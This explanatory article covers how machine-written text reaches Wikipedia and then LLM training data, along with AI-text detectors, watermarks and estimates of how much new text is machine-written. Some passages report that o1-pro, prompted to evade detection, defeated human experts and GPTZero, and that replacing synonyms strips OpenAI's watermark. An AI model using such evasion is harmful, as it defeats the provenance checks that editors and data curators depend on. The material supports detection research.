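# Machine-generated text in Wikipedia and its return to AI training data

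## How Wikipedia is used to build and test language models

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers have written and maintained since 2001. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It can then write text on request. Developers were training language models on Wikipedia well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Since then, people have also used these models to write Wikipedia articles, so one model's output can end up in another's training data. Machine-written text here means text whose wording came mainly from a language model or a translation system, regardless of who posted it.

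### How volunteers write Wikipedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, an American non-profit, hosts Wikipedia, but volunteers write the articles and most of the rules. In November 2026 the English edition had more than 7 million articles. All the editions together had more than 68 million, and editors were making about 15 million changes a month. On most English pages a change appears at once, and other editors check it afterwards if they notice it. Each page has a public revision history, where anyone can see which account added a sentence and when, and can restore an earlier version.

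Wikipedia editors are supposed to write from sources rather than their own knowledge. *Wikimedia data for AI* (Johnson, Kaffee and Redi, 2024) describes three core content policies. Articles must fairly represent the significant viewpoints on their subject (neutral point of view), readers must be able to find a claim in the source cited for it (verifiability), and editors may not draw conclusions that go beyond their sources (no original research). Verifiability is the hardest of these to maintain with machine-written text, because a language model can produce a sentence that reads like an encyclopedia entry but has no source behind it.

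Wikipedia has editions in more than 300 languages. They are not translations of one another, and each has its own editors and norms, so a restriction that English editors adopt does not apply to the other editions. The tools that turn articles into training data mostly treat the editions alike. Johnson and colleagues point out that these tools generally strip out formatting the same way in every language. The same program can clean an edition with thousands of active editors and one that hardly anyone monitors.

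### How the text reaches a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The model assigns a probability to each token that might come next in a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage as the source of both a model's grasp of language and its broad knowledge of the world. The procedure handles human-written and model-written sentences in the same way, so developers who want to treat them differently have to sort the text beforehand.

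The most direct way to use Wikipedia for pretraining is to download a dump, a dated copy of all its articles that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes. Dumps have been available since at least 2005. Developers first remove redirects and other pages without content, then strip out wikitext, the markup editors write in, to leave something close to ordinary prose. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, offers a cleaned version, and Johnson and colleagues counted more than 100,000 downloads of it in August 2024.

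Kandpal and colleagues downloaded the March 2025 dumps of the English-language Wikimedia sites and kept only the latest version of each page, along with the talk pages where editors discuss changes. Their dataset therefore has no revision history. It leaves out false sentences that editors removed before the snapshot but keeps any that they removed afterward.

Wikipedia's text also enters training data through web crawls, which are bulk downloads of web pages. Most open projects use the Common Crawl archive. Crawls can pick up Wikipedia's own pages, and they certainly pick up copies. *Wikipedia Text Reuse* (Alshomary, Völske and colleagues, 2018) compared all of English Wikipedia with a 10% sample of Common Crawl and found 1.6 million reused passages on 4,898 websites. The search method missed perhaps a third of true cases. On nearly all the copying pages, Wikipedia's text made up more than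 90% of the main content, yet 94% of those pages did not contain the word "Wikipedia". A developer who leaves wikipedia.org out of a crawl, or searches the crawl for the encyclopedia's name, will therefore miss most of the copies. Editors who correct a Wikipedia article cannot correct the copies on other sites.

Developers of some models also used Wikipedia to choose which other web pages to include in the training data. *GLaM* (2021), on a Google model, describes a filter trained to distinguish a curated collection (Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites) from other web pages. Meta's LLaMA team scored web pages by their similarity to Wikipedia text and, according to the summary in *Dolma* (2024), also used a classifier to select pages resembling those Wikipedia cites. More recent filters can use different examples of good text. *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute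 for AI, reports taking its examples from four collections, and three of these (OpenHermes, UltraChat and WildChat) consist largely of chatbot answers. A filter trained on such examples might well favour machine-written text.

After pretraining, developers use Wikipedia again to teach models particular tasks, and researchers build benchmarks from it, such as the question-answering test SQuAD. *Olmo 3* describes a case in which developers deliberately trained a model on machine-written text based on Wikipedia, without anyone first posting that text to the encyclopedia. They had another language model, Qwen2.5, write reading-comprehension questions and answers about Wikipedia passages. This material made up 3 billion of the 100 billion tokens in a second training stage. In a trial run, replacing some of the web text in the training data with it raised scores on a group of question-answering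 tests by nearly 2 points.

### How much of the training text is Wikipedia

A developer can train a model on the same text more than once. If a source contains *n* tokens and has weight *w* in the training mixture, a model trained on *T* tokens in total passes over that source *wT/n* times.

OpenAI gave English Wikipedia a weight of 3% in GPT-3's training data, although its 3 billion tokens were only about 0.6% of the text the company had collected (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). Over 300 billion training tokens, the model made 3.4 passes through Wikipedia (the rounded figures here give 3) and less than half a pass through the much larger Common Crawl portion. OpenAI sampled better sources more often and accepted a small amount of overfitting, in which a model memorises repeated text, in exchange for better training data.

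Other developers of that period made similar choices. DeepMind set Wikipedia's weight in the training data at 2% so that its Gopher model would train on all of it once (*Scaling Language Models*, 2021). *GLaM* lists a weight of 6%. Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) reports a weight of 4.5% and 2.45 passes over Wikipedia dumps in 20 languages from June to August 2022.

Training sets have since grown much faster than the encyclopedia. In the first-stage mixture of Olmo 3, Wikipedia and its textbook sister project Wikibooks supply 2.51 billion of 5.93 trillion tokens, or 0.04%. This is about two thirds of the 3.69 billion tokens the developers had available from the two projects, so the model completed less than one pass through them. It was trained on roughly a quarter as many tokens from Wikipedia dumps as GPT-3. However, the developers repeated their best-rated web pages up to seven times, including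 any copies of Wikipedia articles among them.

Wikipedia's share is larger in some training mixtures. Kandpal and colleagues used only openly licensed and public-domain text, which is scarce. They repeated their Wikimedia text six times, bringing it to 8.6% of the mixture for their model Comma v0.1-1T, and raised it to 15.3% in a final phase on selected high-quality sources. These figures cover eight Wikimedia projects and their talk pages, so Wikipedia articles alone account for less. Small research models also tend to have a high share because they train on less text overall. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) used a mixture of only 60 billion tokens, of which 3.62 billion, or 6%, came from Wikipedia. The Olmo 3 team had almost exactly the same amount of Wikipedia text available.

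| Model | Wikipedia's share of pretraining text | Passes over it | Date of the Wikipedia text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3% | 3.4 | 2020 or earlier | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* |
| Gopher | 2% | 1 | 2021 or earlier | *Scaling Language Models* |
| LLaMA | 4.5% | 2.45 | June–August 2022 | *LLaMA* |
| Comma v0.1-1T | 8.6% (all Wikimedia text) | 6 | March 2025 | Kandpal and colleagues |
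| Olmo 3 | 0.04% (with Wikibooks) | about 0.7 | March 2023 | *Olmo 3* |

The leading laboratories no longer publish tables of this kind. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies annually, found that they disclose the least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release. Even fairly detailed reports can be incomplete. *Motif 3* (2026) traces about 70% of the model's 12.5 trillion training tokens to collections released by the chip company NVIDIA, but notes that its list of data is not exhaustive.

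Outsiders have tried to infer the makeup of training data from a model's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer builds its vocabulary from the most common letter sequences in a sample of text, so the vocabulary partly reflects what was in the sample. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used this to estimate a Wikipedia share of 3.7% for Anthropic's Claude, 3.0% for Google's Gemma and zero for OpenAI's GPT-4o. These estimates describe only the tokenizer's training data, and developers can train the model itself on a different mixture.

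The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) supplies the form. According to the trade outlet PYMNTS, providers must list the top 10% of the domain names they scraped, ranked by amount of data. The completed forms, which the independent dataset *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* collects, give sizes in broad bands and mark each category of source with a yes or a no. Such a summary can confirm that a company used Wikipedia, but not how much weight Wikipedia had in training. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* found 80 such summaries and reported problems with vagueness and missing information.

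### The four links of the loop

Machine-written text on Wikipedia can affect a later model only if four things happen in order. Each step may be strong or weak, and the evidence about each is different.

1. Posting: a model writes text, and someone puts it on Wikipedia. The evidence consists of measurements of new and existing articles. Most of these rely on AI-text detectors, programs that score how likely a passage is to be machine-written, so tests of the detectors' error rates come first. Posting also includes machine translation and the older practice of letting bots write articles, both of which weigh most in small-language editions.
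2. Survival: the text is still there when somebody copies the site. Community records such as rules, deletion logs and clean-up lists show what editors catch. Citation audits, in which researchers check whether sources support the claims attached to them, give an idea of what editors miss. Studies of readers and editors matter here too, because survival depends on how many people are still looking.
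3. Entry: the text goes into a training set. Data papers and public summaries are the evidence, and it is good for open models and poor for commercial ones.
4. Effect: the text changes the next model. Theory and training experiments address this link, including the work on model collapse, the loss of quality or variety that can follow when developers train models on the output of earlier ones.

Whether machine-written Wikipedia text enters a training set depends as much on the date of the dump as on the weight given to Wikipedia. LLaMA's Wikipedia text predates ChatGPT, and Olmo 3's comes from March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release, when editors had had little time to paste in its output. Later models can also reuse old dumps. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of research models from November 2026, reused the Olmo 3 mixture with Wikipedia again at 0.04%, so its Wikipedia text was more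 than three and a half years old. Web crawls are usually more recent. Olmo 3's run to the end of December 2024, and where its developers found several near-identical pages, they kept the most recently crawled one. Recent machine-written passages from Wikipedia could therefore have entered Olmo 3's data only through the web portion.

Kandpal and colleagues avoided datasets of model-generated text for licensing reasons. However, their Wikipedia snapshot dates from March 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, so any machine-written text that had survived editing by then would have been included six times.

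Suppose, for illustration, that one token in twenty on Wikipedia were machine-written. If the Wikipedia dump made up 0.04% of a model's pretraining data, it would contribute 20 machine-written tokens per million, and at 8.6% it would contribute 4,300. Copies in the web crawl would add an unknown amount to both figures. A low count is less reassuring for obscure subjects. The basic facts about Paris appear in thousands of documents, so one bad sentence will hardly matter, but for a small village the Wikipedia article and its copies may be nearly all the text there is.

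## How machine-written text is recognised

The revision history of a Wikipedia page shows which account added a paragraph, but not whether the person wrote it or pasted it from a chatbot. Some editors disclose that they used a chatbot. When they don't, other editors and researchers have to infer it from the wording, by reading closely or running an AI-text detector. Several AI companies have also begun to put a hidden statistical mark in the text their models produce, though few people outside those companies can check for it yet.

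### How detectors work

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) divides detectors into two groups. Statistical detectors measure a property that machine-written text tends to have, and they need few or no examples of such text. Trained classifiers learn to distinguish machine-written from human-written text using large numbers of examples.

Many statistical detectors start from perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of *L* tokens *x₁, x₂, …, x_L*, the log-perplexity under model 1 is

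log PPL = −(1/*L*) Σᵢ log *p₁*(*xᵢ*)

where *p₁*(*xᵢ*) is the probability that model 1 gave to the token that actually came next. Language models mostly choose tokens that other language models also rate as likely, so their text tends to have lower perplexity than a person's. The trouble is that perplexity also depends on the subject. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. To a model that sees the answer without the request, "capybara" and "astrophysics" make a strange pair, and the log-perplexity came out at 2.20, well above the average for human and machine text alike. A detector that used perplexity alone would have classed the passage as human.

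Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with a second, closely related model. It calculates how surprised model 1 would be, on average, if model 2 were choosing each next token. This is the cross-perplexity:

log X-PPL = −(1/*L*) Σᵢ Σᵥ *p₂*(*v*) log *p₁*(*v*)

Here *v* runs over every token in the vocabulary, and both models see the same preceding text at each position *i*. The Binoculars score is the ratio of the two:

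score = log PPL / log X-PPL

The denominator is roughly how surprising a machine's text would be in that context, so an odd subject raises both the numerator and the denominator. A human author's choices usually depart further from model 1's predictions than model 2's choices do, which raises the score. Machine text scores low because its tokens are no more surprising than another model's would have been. The capybara passage scored 0.73 (so its log cross-perplexity was about 3.0), well below the 0.901 threshold that separates machine text from human text.

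The Binoculars score measures whether a language model could easily have produced a text, and Hans and colleagues list memorised passages among the cases that need care. Wikipedia passages are likely to be among them, since developers have trained many models on Wikipedia more than once. The score also depends on which pair of models is used. The original version used two forms of the open model Falcon-7B, while *SPADE*, a November 2026 paper on a newer detection method, also ran Binoculars with pairs from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. Two studies that report Binoculars results may therefore not have used the same version of the detector.

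Pangram and GPTZero, two commercial products, are trained classifiers. Developers usually build these by taking a pretrained language model and training it further on passages labelled human or machine, until it scores the two differently. The classifier can learn from vocabulary, phrasing and sentence structure, but also from accidental features of the training set. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) found in *TSM-BENCH* that a classifier they had trained on whole machine-written Wikipedia articles relied heavily on formatting marks such as "==" and "#". An editor who tidies the headings removes that clue. A classifier can also be fitted too closely to one model. Hans and colleagues found that Ghostbuster, which its developers tuned to ChatGPT's output, could not reliably detect text from Meta's LLaMA.

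### Where to set the threshold

Both kinds of detector give a text a score, and someone must choose the threshold beyond which the text counts as machine-written. The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. Changing the threshold to lower one rate generally lowers the other.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust...*, ran the detector Binoculars at two thresholds on 300 English articles, half of them machine-written. At the looser threshold, it caught 66.7% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 2 of the 150 human ones. At the stricter threshold, it flagged no human articles but caught only 40% of the machine-written ones. For articles by o1-pro, OpenAI's most advanced model in the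 test, the stricter threshold cut detection from 73.3% to 10%.

A detector's false positive rate matters more when machine-written text is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new articles are machine-written. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% flags 45 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 10 of the 950 human-written articles, so roughly one flag in six is wrong. If the rate is 5%, it flags about 48 human-written articles, and more than half of its flags are wrong.

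A researcher who only wants to know the overall share can correct for these errors. If the detector flags a share *q* of all articles, the estimated true share is

(*q* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

where FPR and TPR are the two error rates. With 6% flagged, a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 90%, the estimate is 5.6%. But if the detector really catches only half of the machine-written text on Wikipedia, the same 6% implies a true share of 10.2%. The correction is only as good as the error rates that go into it, and those have to come from text like the text on Wikipedia.

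### Tests on Wikipedia text

Most tests of detectors use whole texts that a model wrote from a one-line prompt. Wikipedia editors who see a use for language models tend to want them for smaller jobs, such as drafting a passage, summarising an article or improving its wording. *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on such jobs in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Four models wrote the opening paragraph of a section from material found on the web, wrote an article's introduction from the rest of its text, and reworded biased sentences neutrally. Half of the texts in the test were machine-written, so guessing would score 50%. For the first two tasks, the human-written texts came from versions of articles that predate ChatGPT, so they are very unlikely to be machine-written. Of the eight detectors, the trained classifiers averaged 78% accuracy and the others 58%.

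TSM-Bench is the same team's enlarged version of WETBench, with six models, 12 detectors and the extra task of continuing a paragraph that a person had begun. The two share much of their data, so TSM-Bench isn't independent confirmation. Quaremba and colleagues tested four ready-made detectors, including Binoculars, on English text from GPT-4o. All four were more than 93% accurate on whole articles written from the instruction "Write a Wikipedia article about" a given title, but only 47% to 73% accurate on the editing tasks.

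In a second experiment, the team gave the detectors more help by setting the best threshold for each statistical method and training two classifiers, XLM-RoBERTa and mDeBERTa, separately for each combination of task, language and text-generating model. The table gives the accuracy of Binoculars and the average accuracy of the two classifiers.

| Task | Binoculars: English / Portuguese / Vietnamese | Trained classifiers: English / Portuguese / Vietnamese |
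|---|---|---|
| Opening paragraph of a section | 57.8% / 61.3% / 66.4% | 86.8% / 83.0% / 85.9% |
| Continuing a human paragraph | 52.1% / 55.8% / 60.6% | 85.3% / 85.8% / 87.8% |
| Summary for the introduction | 60.4% / 67.6% / 66.4% | 90.9% / 91.8% / 89.8% |
| Neutral rewrite of a sentence | 51.9% / 55.8% / 55.9% | 64.0% / 66.4% / 64.8% |
| Neutral rewrite of a paragraph | 57.1% (English only) | 79.7% (English only) |

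Editors could expect lower accuracy in practice than the classifiers' figures suggest, because someone looking at a suspicious paragraph does not know which model wrote it or what instructions the model was given. When the researchers trained mDeBERTa on one English task and tested it on the others, average accuracy ranged from 72.1% for summaries to about chance for continuations and rewrites.

Still, these results show that models leave traces in short pieces of Wikipedia text. The ready-made detectors may do poorly because they lack suitable training. In English, mDeBERTa trained on the editing tasks averaged 89.7% across all the test sets, which included whole articles, news stories and reviews. When trained on whole texts, it never got above 73.3% on the editing tasks. Neither benchmark includes Pangram or GPTZero, so the low scores may not apply to them. The machine-written text came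 from GPT-4o and its contemporaries, which are well behind the models that editors could use in late 2026.

### Why a paragraph is harder than an article

A model given only a title must select the content, order and wording, and its usual patterns show in those choices. An editing task removes many of these choices. In WETBench, English paragraphs that GPT-4o mini wrote from titles alone scored 0.17 against the human originals on ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose to 0.47 when the model also received retrieved sources and a list of questions to answer.

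The difference between human and machine text limits how accurately any detector can tell them apart. Let *D* be the total variation distance between the two sources, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of possible texts. *D* is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. On a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts, no detector can have an average accuracy above (1 + *D*)/2. Instructions that make a model's text more like human writing reduce *D* and therefore lower this limit.

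Each additional token gives a detector a little more evidence, so two sources that are hard to tell apart from a sentence may be easy to tell apart from a page. The trained classifiers in TSM-Bench scored nearly 16 percentage points higher on rewritten English paragraphs than on rewritten sentences. Mixed authorship makes detection harder. Binoculars did little better than guessing on English paragraphs that a person had begun and a model had finished, probably because its score averages over the whole text, including the human part.

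Summaries were the easiest task for the trained classifiers. Quaremba and colleagues suggest this is because the distinctive style of Wikipedia introductions gives classifiers strong cues.

The low scores for neutral rewrites deserve less weight than the others. In the English sentence pairs used as examples, human editors had deleted 14% of the words on average and added 7%, and the models learned to make similarly small changes. Because a person wrote most of the words in such a sentence, it would not count as machine-written in the sense used here, and a detector is arguably right to label it human.

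### How well people do

Wikipedia volunteers say that heavy users of language models can recognise machine-written articles about 90% of the time. That figure probably comes from a study by Russell and colleagues, who paid nine people to judge whether English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words were machine-written. The human articles came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and each had a machine-written counterpart with the same title and subtitle.

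Four of the readers did not use language models for writing. They caught 56.7% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, which is close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five often used the models for writing or editing. In the first batch of 60 articles, they caught 92.7% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones, although nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right. Across all 300 articles, the majority verdict of these five was wrong once.

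Individual readers were less dependable than the group. One of the five did well on articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but caught only 16.7% of those by o1-pro, and none after the researchers instructed o1-pro to evade detection. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. The researchers had found the first of the five by noticing an excellent score, then recruited four others with a similar background. Their results show what experienced readers can achieve, but not how well a typical frequent user of ChatGPT would do.

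Detection software varied just as much on the same 300 articles. Pangram caught 98% of the machine-written ones, with a false positive rate of 2%. GPTZero caught 85.3%, with a false positive rate under 1%, but its detection rate fell to 46.7% on the o1-pro articles written to evade detection. When GPT-4o was asked to judge the articles, it identified all the plain GPT-4o ones but only 6.7% of the disguised o1-pro ones, and a written guide to the experts' clues did not help it identify more of the disguised articles.

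All of these were complete magazine or newspaper articles. The closest equivalent on Wikipedia is a new page pasted in whole, so the 90% figure should not be applied to single paragraphs. The share of accusations that are right can also be well below 90%. If 50 of 1,000 articles were machine-written, a reader with the experts' average error rates would correctly flag about 46 and wrongly flag about 31, so about 60% of the flags would be right.

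### "Signs of AI writing"

Volunteers list the signs they look for on a Wikipedia page called "Signs of AI writing". One is inflated content, such as a paragraph claiming that a minor railway station reflects the enduring heritage of its region. Another is vocabulary that models use far more often than people do. A third is formatting that doesn't belong on Wikipedia, such as headings and bold text written in Markdown, which chatbots use, instead of wikitext. The most conclusive signs are leftovers from the chatbot itself, since hardly anyone would type them by hand.

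These signs have changed as the products have. In 2023, careless editors sometimes pasted in a chatbot's remark that it was a language model, or that its knowledge ended on a certain date. After chatbots gained web search, the leftovers were more often broken citation codes, or links tagged to show that the reader had come from ChatGPT. The vocabulary has also changed. "Delve" was notorious in 2023 and 2024, then became less common. In the study by Russell and colleagues, published in January 2025, the experts' clues included "vibrant", "crucial" and "testament". By August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gave the word "quietly" and the sentence pattern "this isn't X, it's Y" as examples. A list of words therefore goes out of date, and people can use a published list to see which words to remove.

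Many of the signs are also common in human prose. The inexperienced readers in Russell's study tended to treat unusual words and a neutral tone as evidence of machine writing. On Wikipedia, where policy requires a neutral tone, that habit would produce many false accusations. Software can make similar mistakes. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged between 48% and 76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. Those detectors are old, and the figures are weak evidence about current products. But many Wikipedia contributors write in a second language, and a detector's average false positive rate may be a badly misleading guide to how often it wrongly flags their work.

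### Watermarks

The company that runs a model can add a watermark to its text, so that the text can be recognised without guessing from style. When several next words are suitable, the model normally uses a random number to choose between them. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine that number. Readers see nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices in a passage match it more often than expected by chance.

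Google's version, SynthID-Text, dates from 2024. From August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. Anthropic chose a form of SynthID-Text and applies it worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. It is also adding the mark to models it released before August 2. On October 5, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* announced a text watermark but described the technology as early and significantly limited. OpenAI planned to introduce it for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU over the following weeks, according to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026). Business customers using OpenAI's API can switch it on anywhere. On December 2, Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* presented a system that detected 91–95% of marked text at a false positive rate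 of 0.1%.

In OpenAI's tests, at a target false positive rate of 1%, its detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (around 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens. Replacing a tenth of the words in 400-token passages with synonyms lowered detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter lowered it to 17%, according to *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a Chinese newspaper interview with the first author of OpenAI's technical paper.

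An encyclopedia article full of names, dates and titles will carry less of a watermark than an essay does, because the model has fewer choices of words. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", after which only one continuation is correct, so the next word can't carry a watermark. If a model only lightly proofreads a person's text, it may contribute too few words for the watermark to be detected. A translation carries the full watermark even if a person wrote and checked the original, because the model chooses every word. A positive result shows that a model was probably involved but not how much of the content came from it.

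Volunteers cannot yet make much use of watermarks. Each company's detector recognises only that company's watermark, and OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organisations use its detector. People who run an open model on their own computers can leave the watermark out. Most of the text that editors pasted into Wikipedia between late 2022 and mid-2026 has no watermark. Companies that train models hold the keys to their own watermarks, so they could search a new Wikipedia dump for their own models' output before training on it. They could not find other companies' text, or text that Wikipedia's editors had since substantially reworded.

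## How much new Wikipedia text is machine-written

One of the first estimates came from Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), three researchers at Princeton University. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, they ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on 2,909 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024. They left out articles of fewer than 100 words. For comparison, they used 2,965 articles from before March 2022, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 and writing with language models began to spread. Hardly any of these can be machine-written, so a flag on one is almost certainly a mistake. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of the older articles.

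At those thresholds, GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles (5.4%) and Binoculars flagged 96 (3.3%). Brooks and colleagues subtracted the 1% they expected to be flagged by mistake from GPTZero's figure to get 4.36%. They call this a lower bound because they did not try to measure how many machine-written articles the detectors missed. The subtraction is slightly too small, because GPTZero flagged 39 of the older English articles (1.3%). Binoculars flagged 31 (1.0%). Subtracting these rates gives a lower bound of 4.0% from GPTZero and 2.3% from Binoculars.

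Both detectors flagged 45 of the new articles and none of the old ones. If their flags were unrelated, they would have both flagged about five new articles and fewer than one old article by chance, so random error is unlikely to explain most of the 45.

The team ran the same test on new articles in three other languages.

| Edition | New articles tested | Flagged by at least one detector | Footnotes per sentence, flagged articles | Footnotes per sentence, all new articles |
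|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,909 | 207 (7.1%) | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| French | 3,138 | 174 (5.5%) | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| German | 3,907 | 249 (6.4%) | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Italian | 3,003 | 206 (6.9%) | 0.55 | 0.50 |

About two percentage points of each share in the table are probably false positives, because each of the two detectors adds 1%. The lower shares outside English are only weak evidence that editors there used language models less, because GPTZero supported French but not German or Italian at the time, and Binoculars misses more machine-written text outside English.

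One person can also shift these numbers. In Italian, 57 of the 206 flagged articles came from a single prolific editor, who had noted that they were translations from French Wikipedia. Only Binoculars flagged them. The flags are correct in the sense used here if a translation system produced the wording, but if the editor translated by hand, more than a quarter of the Italian total are false positives.

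### What the flagged articles were like

Brooks and colleagues read the edit histories of the 45 English articles that both detectors had flagged and looked at what else their creators had done on the site. Several of the articles shared an author.

Eight advertised small businesses, restaurants, websites and the like, and were often the first page their creator had made. One linked to a personal YouTube video about a winery; the video had fewer than 100 views. Another described an estate in the United Kingdom and its supposedly notable former residents. The editor who deleted it found that almost all its links were dead, that one was labelled "fictional", and that the house was "coincidentally up for sale at the moment".

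Another eight articles pushed a point of view on a political subject. One user wrote five of them, on contested episodes in Albanian history. In an existing article, that user changed the outcome of a conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory" and removed text that contradicted the change. About an hour later, the user created a new article on an uprising in the same conflict. Wikipedia later deleted the pages and banned the user for operating several accounts. Two other articles were nominally about topics such as a type of weapon or a political movement, but were mostly about JD Vance or Volodymyr Zelensky.

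In three cases the creator had labelled the article as a translation. Many of the others seemed to be written by people who knew a narrow subject, such as snake breeds, fungi, Indian dishes or American football players, and used a model to write about it faster. Some of these were well structured and well cited. Overall, though, the 207 flagged English articles had about a third fewer footnotes per sentence than new articles generally, and about a fifth as many links to other pages for their length. The footnote pattern did not hold in Italian, perhaps because of the 57 translations.

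### Objections to the estimate

The paper drew a critical review in *The Signpost*, a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers. In *"As many as 5%" of new English Wikipedia articles*, Bayer first objects that Brooks and colleagues do not report how many of the 45 articles were eventually deleted. Most carried a warning from an editor or a bot, for instance that they cited no sources. The study's figure therefore describes what people post, and there may be much less machine-written text in what readers see or in a dump that a developer downloads some months later.

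Bayer's other objections concern the detectors. Binoculars scored almost perfectly on Wikipedia text in its developers' tests, but the machine-written articles in those tests were generated with a simple prompt that gave a title and asked for at least 250 words. Editors in 2024 were using models in more varied ways. The two detectors also often disagreed. Of the 207 English articles that at least one of them flagged, both flagged 45.

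The old and new articles were also prepared differently. The older text came from a ready-made collection whose makers had stripped the wikitext with a standard program, while Brooks and colleagues took the new text from Wikipedia's rendered pages and cleaned it themselves. Detectors can react to stray formatting, as Quaremba and colleagues found with a classifier that relied on heading marks, so some of the rise could come from the difference in cleaning. The agreement on 45 articles does not rule this out, because a formatting difference could push both detectors in the same direction. Brooks and colleagues published their code but withheld the list of articles to protect the editors concerned, which makes the point hard to settle.

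Bayer also doubts that a threshold with a 1% false positive rate on old articles will have the same rate on new ones. The older articles had survived to March 2022, some through years of editing. A month's new pages include advertising that editors will soon delete, and human advertising copy has some of the same inflated tone as a chatbot's. If the detector mistakes that copy for machine-written text, the estimate will be too high.

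Another problem with the baseline has the opposite effect. The Falcon models inside Binoculars trained on Wikipedia, and Binoculars tends to mistake text that its models have memorised for machine writing. Falcon came out in 2023, so it cannot have memorised articles from August 2024. A threshold strict enough to avoid flagging the memorised articles is therefore stricter than necessary for the new ones, and misses more of the machine-written text among them.

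Brooks and colleagues found that, among the older articles, those with more edits tended to get slightly higher machine-writing scores. They infer that the baseline overstates the false positive rate for new pages and that their estimate is therefore conservative. Bayer argues that if more human editing makes text look more machine-written, people should trust the detectors less.

### Correcting for what the detectors miss

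The lower bound assumes that the detector catches every machine-written article. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use for imperfect disease tests, corrects for both false positives and missed articles. With a flagged share of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%, it gives a true share of 5.1% (0.04 / 0.79) if the detector catches 80% of machine-written articles, and 8.2% (0.04 / 0.49) if it catches 50%.

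Nobody has measured the detectors' true positive rate on articles that editors posted to Wikipedia, because nobody has a set of such articles with known authorship. The nearest substitute is a test by Russell and colleagues on magazine and newspaper articles, in which GPTZero caught 85.3% of the machine-written ones and Binoculars, at its stricter threshold, caught 40%. Adjusting for those rates changes the English results from August 2024 to 4.8% for GPTZero and 5.8% for Binoculars. The two studies used different thresholds, so the adjusted results are this close partly by luck. Even so, much of the disagreement between the detectors disappears after correcting for the larger share of machine-written text that Binoculars misses.

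The overlap between the detectors gives another rough check without an outside test. Subtracting the expected false positives leaves about 120 articles that GPTZero flagged correctly and about 67 that Binoculars did. Binoculars flagged 45 of GPTZero's 120, or 38%. If it flagged the same share of all machine-written articles, its 67 correct flags imply a total of about 180, or 6% of the sample. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by trapping twice and counting the animals caught both times. The method underestimates the total when the same animals are easy to catch each time. A similar bias is likely here, because both detectors should easily flag a page pasted straight from a chatbot.

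An estimate of 5% to 6% for August 2024 therefore seems reasonable. The true share is more likely to be higher than lower, unless the difference in text cleaning substantially inflated the estimate.

### Newer figures from Pangram

By the end of 2025 the flagged share was much higher. The detection company Pangram flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts on English Wikipedia then, and 15% to 16% in early 2026, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026). The article is a French summary of an October 2026 interview in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* with Ellia Lebleu, who worked with Pangram on the measurements. Lebleu is a doctoral student in artificial intelligence at the French research institute Inria and co-founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who find and remove machine-written text. AI agents wrote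 the summary, which was published without a human check and gives no sample sizes.

Lebleu regards the figures as a very cautious minimum because Pangram produced no false positives on text from before ChatGPT. Wiki Education, an American non-profit that helps university classes edit Wikipedia, also ran years of old student work through Pangram and got "zero hits from before late 2022" (*Wikipedia in the age of generative AI*, 2026). The strength of this evidence depends on how many texts were tested. If a detector flags none of *n* human-written texts, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is 1% for 300 texts and 0.1% for 3,000.

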